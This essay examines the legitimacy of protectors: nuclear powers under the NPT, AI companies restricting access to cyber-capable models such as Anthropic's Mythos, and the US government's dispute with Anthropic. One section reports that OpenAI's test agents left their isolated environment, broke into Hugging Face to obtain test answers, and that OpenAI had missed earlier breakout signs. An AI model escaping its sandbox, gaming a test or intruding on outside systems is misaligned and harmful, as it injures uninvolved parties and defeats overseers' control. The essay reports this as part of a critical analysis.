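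The treaty also has a much better claim to consent than the Engagement of 1650 had. Most non-nuclear members joined because they didn't want the bomb or feared that a neighbour would get it. Ireland had campaigned for such an agreement since 1958. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Some others signed under pressure, including South Korea, whose American protector had warned it to abandon a weapons programme. Members may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, though a country that tried this today could expect sanctions and perhaps an attack.

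The original treaty ran for twenty-five years. In May 1995 its members met in New York and, without a vote, extended it indefinitely. The United States lobbied hard for the extension, and the other members obtained concessions in return, including a fuller review every five years, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

Many of the states without nuclear weapons may have regretted making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. As long as it had to be renewed, they could refuse to renew it until the five nuclear powers had done more to disarm. They gave up this leverage, and the five kept their weapons. By Pettit's standard, the non-nuclear states' free agreement could not make up for losing it.

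### Discrimination and the law on nuclear weapons

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 because it thought the treaty discriminated between countries. Its diplomats wanted to limit the growth of existing arsenals as well as the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. After India's tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, accused the established powers of practising "nuclear apartheid".

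India's charge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates is accurate, since the treaty has one rule for five countries and another for everyone else, but it is a weaker defence of India's own bomb. If it is unfair that only some countries can threaten to destroy a city, the remedy is for every country to have the bomb or for none to have it, and only the second would make people safer. Pakistan tested its bombs within weeks of India's tests in 1998, so India's response to discrimination exposed its own citizens to a new danger.

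Courts have not recognised a special right for the five either. In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The judges could not decide whether it might be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part, which was adopted on the president's casting vote.

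That uncertain exception doesn't favour the five nuclear powers. If survival could ever justify using the bomb, a small country with a hostile neighbour would have a stronger claim to one than the United States, whose survival few countries could threaten without their own nuclear weapons.

The judges unanimously found a duty both to negotiate towards complete nuclear disarmament and to conclude those negotiations. This reading of Article VI is stricter than the five would have chosen, but an advisory opinion is not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, asked the Court to hold all nine nuclear-armed states to this duty. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in such cases. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against all three without ruling on disarmament, because it found that the Marshall Islands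 had no existing legal dispute with any of them. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the president's vote again decided it.

In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the bomb for every country that joins. The treaty removes the discrimination that India complained of, since a nuclear-armed state could join only by agreeing to destroy its weapons. More than seventy countries have joined, but none has the bomb. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) finds that a growing majority of states favour disarmament, while 42 countries are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence.

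The Prohibition Treaty cannot bind countries that reject it, and nuclear powers argue that it would disarm countries that comply while leaving cheats with bombs. This is a serious problem for any plan to abolish nuclear weapons. But their argument resembles the American position of 1946, because under both, a country with the bomb decides whether others are trustworthy enough for it to disarm.

### The record on disarmament

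The five can point to real reductions. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and the American and Soviet governments, and later the Russian one, have since dismantled most of theirs. SIPRI (2026) gives these estimates by country:

| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Total with retired warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
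| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 in a year, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by 131. One year's increase doesn't prove much, since 91 of these warheads are Russian and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes the Russian increase partly to new information. But other evidence also suggests a buildup. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's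 arsenal.

Russia and the United States also lost their last agreed limits when New START expired in February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each to deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads and to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did too. Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that China resists, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. Each government can thus cite another's weapons as a reason not to reduce its own, and because of this mutual provocation, nobody carries out Article VI.

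In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. Such a statement is welcome, but a government can make it without dismantling any weapons.

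The NPT's members had met that spring for their five-yearly review, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February. The American delegate blamed the failure on Iran, which he said had refused access to inspectors and enriched uranium beyond any civilian purpose. Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them, and that the American, British and French refusal to disarm broke the treaty. Both complaints can be true, because Iran's failure to satisfy inspectors would break its own promise, and Israel, which has an undeclared arsenal and never signed the treaty, had no standing under it to enforce that promise by war.

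Observers disagree about how much the five were to blame for the outcome. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The drafts support Chatham House. By the fourth version, the United Nations reports, delegates had removed a call for a successor to New START, a reference to no first use and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the bomb indefinitely. They had also removed or weakened language on legally binding security assurances. If Iran and the United States had then settled their dispute, the conference would have adopted a text that required very little of the five.

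The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may survive. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda calls it bent rather than broken, since its members still regard it as essential. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others will keep their promises if the nuclear powers don't keep their own.

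A nuclear power's breach of its commitments doesn't free every other state to build a bomb. Bader points out that breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made their promises to one another as well as to the five recognized nuclear powers. Russia has surely lost any right to complain if Ukraine seeks a bomb, but Ukraine also gave its promise to Moldova and Slovakia, which have not attacked it and would have to live next to a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Russia's breach alone doesn't cancel Ukraine's obligation to them, though they might release Ukraine from it, or Ukraine's need might become so desperate that breaking it could be excused.

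The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) how people can lose the standing to condemn an act that is still wrong, either because they have done the same thing themselves or because they share responsibility for the other person's doing it. Both apply to the five recognized nuclear powers, in differing degrees. They may still help to stop a new country from getting the bomb, and in an emergency they may be the only ones who can. But when they demand obedience on the ground that the bomb is too dangerous for anyone to have, that is also a reason to take away theirs. South Africa can make the same demand without that difficulty because it has dismantled its bombs.

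## AI companies that build dangerous models and decide who may use them

Some AI companies warn that their technology is dangerous but continue to develop it, whereas South Africa dismantled its bombs before asking other countries to do without them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to chosen organisations so they could defend themselves against hackers. In September its rival OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale, and kept the strongest cyber functions for selected users. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

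A hospital's safety from hackers now depends partly on what these two companies build and whom they allow to use it, although neither company can tax or arrest anyone.

### Who could use Mythos

Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the defence scheme, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

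Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Four of the eleven, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. These four make or run much of the world's computing equipment, so Anthropic had good reason to include them regardless of their investments.

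Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and agreed to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which anyone may use and copy and volunteers often maintain.

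Access has since widened:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a related model that blocks some risky requests, and existing partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, without being able to instruct it directly |
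| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that the company did not name the partners or their countries. Choosing organisations by how many people depend on them is sensible, and some of the benefit reaches people outside the scheme. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a village clinic is safer once it installs the update. But the clinic may also use a booking program from a small firm that has no access. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had at the time.

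Under the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for the lowest level of access, and Anthropic offers none to people on its free plan. The company considers what applicants do, whether it can confirm who they are, and whether someone might force them to hand over their access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spies or police. For the highest level, Anthropic and the American government review each organisation together. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw any access it has granted.

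According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this later version also costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview, at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is for general use, so members of the public already use the restricted model, but with filters that stop it from doing certain things.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

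A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, but they describe a substantial benefit.

Open-source projects had a harder time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company said that many maintainers had only recently received their reports, that it had probably missed some repairs in its count, and that volunteers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

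In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. In November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629. The comparable figures in May were 1,596 and 97, as relayed at the time by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list. The share with a known repair had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those 4,458 will turn out to be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

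Anthropic has partly addressed Schneier's complaint about trust. For each finding, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the code. This makes it hard to invent or alter findings afterwards, but it doesn't help an outsider judge how serious an unrepaired flaw is.

Anthropic did not write the faulty code. It is like a locksmith who builds a machine that can open most of the locks in town. The locks were always weak, but few burglars were skilled enough to pick them. His machine makes every old lock more dangerous to rely on, so he ought to warn people and keep the machine out of burglars' hands, both of which Anthropic has tried to do.

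A reader commenting under Schneier's post quotes a harsher view from a blogger, who asks why Anthropic doesn't attach a repair to each report and thinks the omission "looks like pressure to pay for protection". The accusation seems too strong, because Anthropic doesn't charge maintainers for its reports, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers who find flaws in the company's own systems from demanding payment for revealing them. It would be extortion if Anthropic told a maintainer that it would keep the details private only for a fee.

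Maintainers are nonetheless under some pressure. People who find a flaw have long made it public after about 90 days, so that developers can't ignore it. That deadline is reasonable when a human expert finds three flaws a year, but a volunteer who gets forty reports in a month may be unable to deal with them in time. Anthropic sells a tool that suggests repairs. In August it also promised 35 million dollars for open-source security, but in credits for its own models (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic, 2026). A volunteer may well need help from another person more than credits.

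### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

A company that sells defences gains when people fear attacks, much as Tilly's preacher gains from fear of hellfire. Outsiders therefore need measurements that don't come from the seller. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

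In one set of tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of them. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

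A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that such abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

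Anthropic had therefore not made up the danger. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, and that nobody could yet be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Stronger evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had switched off filters that normally block such behaviour. The test was supposed to run in isolation. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face, a company that stores other people's AI models and data,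 had no part in the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with help from its own open-source models. It made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

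OpenAI did not intend any of this, but it had chosen to weaken the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August the company also acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By the standard that international lawyers apply to states that plead necessity, OpenAI's contribution was surely substantial. Anthropic afterwards searched its own records and found three similar cases involving its models, according to Fortune (2026).

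Like the camper who started a forest fire, OpenAI first had a duty to Hugging Face to stop the attack, say what had happened and help repair the damage. It investigated with Hugging Face, told the software's maker about the flaw its models had used, shut down the unreleased model involved, and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls.

It also gave Hugging Face a place in its trusted access programme, which lets selected defenders use its models with fewer restrictions, and in the same statement encouraged other defenders to apply. This may have been good advice, since a company that has just seen what its models can do knows a lot about the danger. But joining the programme leaves Hugging Face relying on the company that harmed it.

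TechSpot reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, instead wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to commit a large amount of computing power to building defences. With the records, any researcher could study the attack without depending on OpenAI's summary. Computing power is closer to compensation than a place in the programme, because defenders could decide how to use it.

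Hugging Face might have trouble getting either from a court. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor, points out that if an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on a test, the company would have been liable even if it had hired and supervised him carefully. Because AI models did it, Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI had been careless, and OpenAI has most of the evidence. Weil would treat AI companies like keepers of wild animals, who are liable for the harm an escaped animal does no matter how well they caged it.

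Weil's rule seems right for a company that profits from keeping the tiger. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the costs of such a test to outsiders "a classic externality", meaning that the company doing the testing doesn't bear them, as it would under Weil's rule. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the group wants a court order to prevent another hack, and that OpenAI considers the case without merit.

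### Whether the companies run a racket

Taken literally, the definition of a protection racket covers much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do. They build models that could make attacks easier, and they charge for models that help defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It observes that by restricting access, the companies can prevent criminals from getting frightening abilities and still make money from those abilities.

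A gang breaks windows in order to be paid to stop, whereas the danger from AI models is a by-product of making them useful. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning, which customers would want even if there were no cyberattacks. Anthropic doesn't attack firms that decline to buy, and those firms also benefit when it keeps the model from criminals. Early modern kings also created a danger as a by-product when they dismissed soldiers who then became bandits. The kings had saved money by underpaying these soldiers, and AI companies similarly profit from the training that makes their models dangerous. That gives the companies obligations to the people they endanger, but it doesn't make them extortionists.

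AI companies can have a bad incentive even when the danger they create is a by-product of their work. Willison (2026) relays an argument by the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model in the AI Security Institute's tests did better the more money the testers spent on running it. If that continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws in their software than attackers spend on exploiting them. Each improvement in the models would then oblige defenders to buy more from the companies that made it. Without anyone having planned it, the companies would be charging for protection from a danger that they kept renewing.

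Anthropic hopes that defenders will have a permanent advantage once developers have repaired the old flaws and begun checking new code before releasing it. That depends largely on whether the flaws run out, and the Firefox figures can support either view. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, which attackers can no longer exploit in an updated browser. But the earlier model had presumably missed most of them, so a later model may find hundreds more.

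For now, a customer who pays for a Mythos scan is paying partly to find mistakes that programmers made long before Anthropic existed, which is honest protection by Tilly's standard. The customer is also paying for safety from attackers who may soon have models as good as Mythos. Anthropic can take much less credit for that part if its own work helped produce those models. As with the gang that had fought its rivals, the baseline should leave out any danger the protector wrongly added. How much Anthropic added depends on what other companies would have done without it.

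### "Others would have built it anyway"

Anthropic said in its announcement that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. This is the replaceability argument, with the added claim that if someone is going to build the model, it is better for a careful company to build it first and give defenders a head start.

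The factual premise is fairly strong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already above the institute's trend in May, though behind the newer Mythos Preview, and by July OpenAI's models were able to break into a real company. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 lists scores on a test of cyberattack scenarios of 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber. Each company's models were tested on different tasks, so the near tie is weak evidence, but the gap doesn't look large.

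Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter even more, because nobody can take them back. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models in general ability by about three months on average. The lag in hacking may be different. Other people were also finding some of the same flaws by other means. The security firm VulnCheck noticed that developers seem to have released fixes for several flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them. Another firm, AISLE, had found one of the flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

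Even so, Anthropic can't use the argument to claim both that it has added little danger and that it gives defenders plenty of time. If rivals are only three months behind, defenders get only a three-month head start, but if rivals are two years behind, Anthropic is responsible for the existence of the most dangerous model for those two years.

A company that builds first may also speed up its rivals. Suppose that without Anthropic, a rival would finish a dangerous model in month nine and release it to everyone, giving attackers and defenders access at the same time. Now suppose Anthropic finishes an equally capable model in month zero and lends it only to defenders, and the rival, seeing what is possible, finishes in month five. Defenders get a five-month head start, but attackers get such a model four months earlier than they otherwise would have.

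Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much defenders can repair in five months. Companies with paid staff can repair a lot. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a less capable, publicly available model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. By November, nearly seven months after the launch, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. A clinic that depends on software maintained by volunteers might have been better off with four more months in which nobody had the model.

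Every company in the race can argue that a rival would have built the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI can each say this about the other, and both may be right, yet the danger exists only because all the companies keep building. This is mutual provocation, as when nuclear powers cite each other's weapons to justify their own. If each company is right that stopping alone would achieve little, they all have a reason to agree on a common limit and to support someone who could enforce it.

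A defender of Anthropic might answer that no such agreement exists yet, and that if the careful companies withdrew, the careless ones would lead AI development. This is the best argument for building, but it holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and each company is inclined to believe that about itself. After July, outsiders have reason to want more than Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic also says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and a company elsewhere could cite that as a reason to go faster.

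### Control over a model and authority over other people

When Anthropic decides who may use its Mythos model, it is mostly controlling something it owns. A gunsmith who refuses to sell a rifle to a stranger does the same, and he isn't claiming to rule the stranger. To claim exclusive authority, Anthropic would have to say that a rival wrongs it by building such a model.

Neither company says this. In its announcement, Anthropic states that no organisation can solve these problems alone, invites other AI companies to help set standards, and suggests that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Both companies have asked for outside regulation and promised to accept outside evaluation, whereas a racketeer doesn't usually seek outside oversight.

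Anthropic comes closest to exclusive authority in its dealings with customers. Under the October rules, a security firm approved to use the model needs separate permission to use it on a client's code, and can't yet apply to offer clients a scanner built on it. Anthropic already sells such a scanner and is working with chosen partners on others. It has a safety reason for the restrictions, since a client might misuse a badly designed product, but it also competes with the products whose safety it judges. This still falls well short of a claim to rule, because the restrictions bind only firms that have accepted them in a contract, and those firms remain free to use another company's model.

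Even ordinary control can give a company too much power over other people's safety if the company is the only judge of how it uses that control. OpenAI wrote the scale on which GPT-6 Astra rates as "Critical", applied it to its own model and chose who would get the strongest functions. The International Court of Justice told Hungary that a state can't be the sole judge of its own emergency, and the same objection applies to a company that assesses a danger it created.

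The value of outside evaluation depends on who controls the evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The earlier warning signs were therefore outside their task, and the public learned of those signs from OpenAI itself.

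Anthropic has also chosen many of its own checkers. It engaged the six security firms that review its findings, and it supported the development of two of the tests on which, it reports, Mythos Preview came first. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and the AI Security Institute's tests are consistent with them.

Pettit's example of the woman with the passport suggests how such promises could be made more reliable. Her friend can hold her to her own rule because he keeps the passport even when she asks for it back early. An evaluator could constrain an AI company in a similar way if it had the power to choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval and delay a release. An evaluator that the company can dismiss is useful only as long as the company wants its findings.

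### Customers and everyone else

A bank that signs up for Mythos has agreed to Anthropic's terms. Its consent is real, since it has lawyers, can leave, and can try OpenAI instead, though fear of attackers with similar models may partly motivate it. As with the drowning swimmer, that fear matters more if the company offering help also put the bank in danger. The bank has also consented only to buy a service. It hasn't agreed on behalf of its depositors that Anthropic should develop such models at all.

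Most of the people affected, such as the volunteer with forty unread reports or a patient whose hospital runs old software, have not agreed to anything. Hugging Face had not consented to take part in OpenAI's test. These people also can't easily opt out. Hardly anyone can live without depending on computers, and moving to another country would make no difference, so, like Hume's passenger, they can't be said to consent by staying.

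Polls suggest that many people would have asked for different terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred speed. The survey was a poll rather than a vote, it took place before Mythos existed, and a general preference for rules doesn't show what people would think of any particular release. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that the American public has quietly accepted the risk. People in other countries face the same risk and have even less influence over American companies.

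Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't claim that the public has consented to the decisions his company makes about AI. In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make such decisions. Amodei said that no one had. He was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making them, he said, and this was one reason he had long called for regulation.

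Amodei's admission that nobody chose him is more honest than most rulers have been about their claims to rule. Cnut, for example, told the English how much he had spent on protecting them but left out where the danger had come from. But the admission doesn't give Amodei authority he lacks. Simmons's comparison of the state with a business applies directly to Anthropic, because Anthropic is a business. However much good it does, it can't enrol people who never asked for its services.

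Amodei could reply that he isn't asking anyone to obey him, only deciding what his company will do with its own model until a government makes better rules. That fairly describes the restrictions on Mythos, which need no one's consent, just as a man needs no permission to lock up his own tiger. But building the model, like keeping a tiger on a crowded street, imposes a risk on other people even if access is restricted. Those people have good reason to want the restrictions, and they can still object that the company never asked them before it built the model.

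## The United States government as promoter and controller of advanced AI

Amodei wants a government to make the rules for dangerous AI. The American government is the obvious candidate, since it can pass laws that bind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Americans can vote its leaders out. But it also buys AI models for its armed forces and spy agencies, and it has refused to slow their development. The authority it can legitimately claim as a protector depends partly on how much of the danger it has helped to produce.

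### What the government builds, buys and encourages

Private companies trained the leading American models, mostly with investors' money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, and it signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026 alone. That is 150 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so Anthropic's model, Claude, would almost certainly exist without the Pentagon.

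The government has had more influence on how people use the models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the government's dealings with Anthropic. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users were looser than those for other customers and allowed offensive cyber operations. That month Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to include a clause allowing "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. Federal research programmes also advance the technology. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started in November 2025, the Department of Energy is building an AI platform from federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers.

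The administration has also resisted limits on the companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". It adds that the administration thinks too much regulation would weaken the country against China. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

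That order makes the government's position harder to defend. If the government had only declined to regulate, it would be like the social workers who left Joshua DeShaney with his father. The Supreme Court did not hold those workers responsible for the danger. By also trying to stop California from regulating, the government is closer to the gang that forbids residents to post their own guards. A single national rule would be simpler for companies than fifty state ones, and the order asked officials to draft one for Congress, but the government can challenge state laws before that rule exists.

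The government buys and promotes dangerous AI more than it makes it. Most of the danger is a by-product of work that companies would do anyway, but the government has encouraged that work and asked for fewer limits on some of its most dangerous uses.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform for its staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control.

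Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to deal with. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records because nobody has time to read them all, but a model could read them in a day. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

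According to Lin's summary in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had expected officials to telephone for permission if they needed an exception during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei replied that the company had no objection to that use. Still, an officer under fire can't wait for a company's permission, and the Pentagon had reason to want that question settled in advance.

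On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

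Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two different laws.

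Michael justified it in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the risk had grown because the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two answers

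Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because each law required a separate case. The judges reached opposite conclusions:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate one |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
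| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in late November | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Anthropic had also shown that it cannot see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems. That left only the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe because Hegseth had just threatened to declare Anthropic essential, and officials were later discussing how to use Mythos. She agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it may not punish one for criticising it.

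In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a supplier can manipulate a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a company that openly builds limits into its product. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would also make a haulage contractor a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

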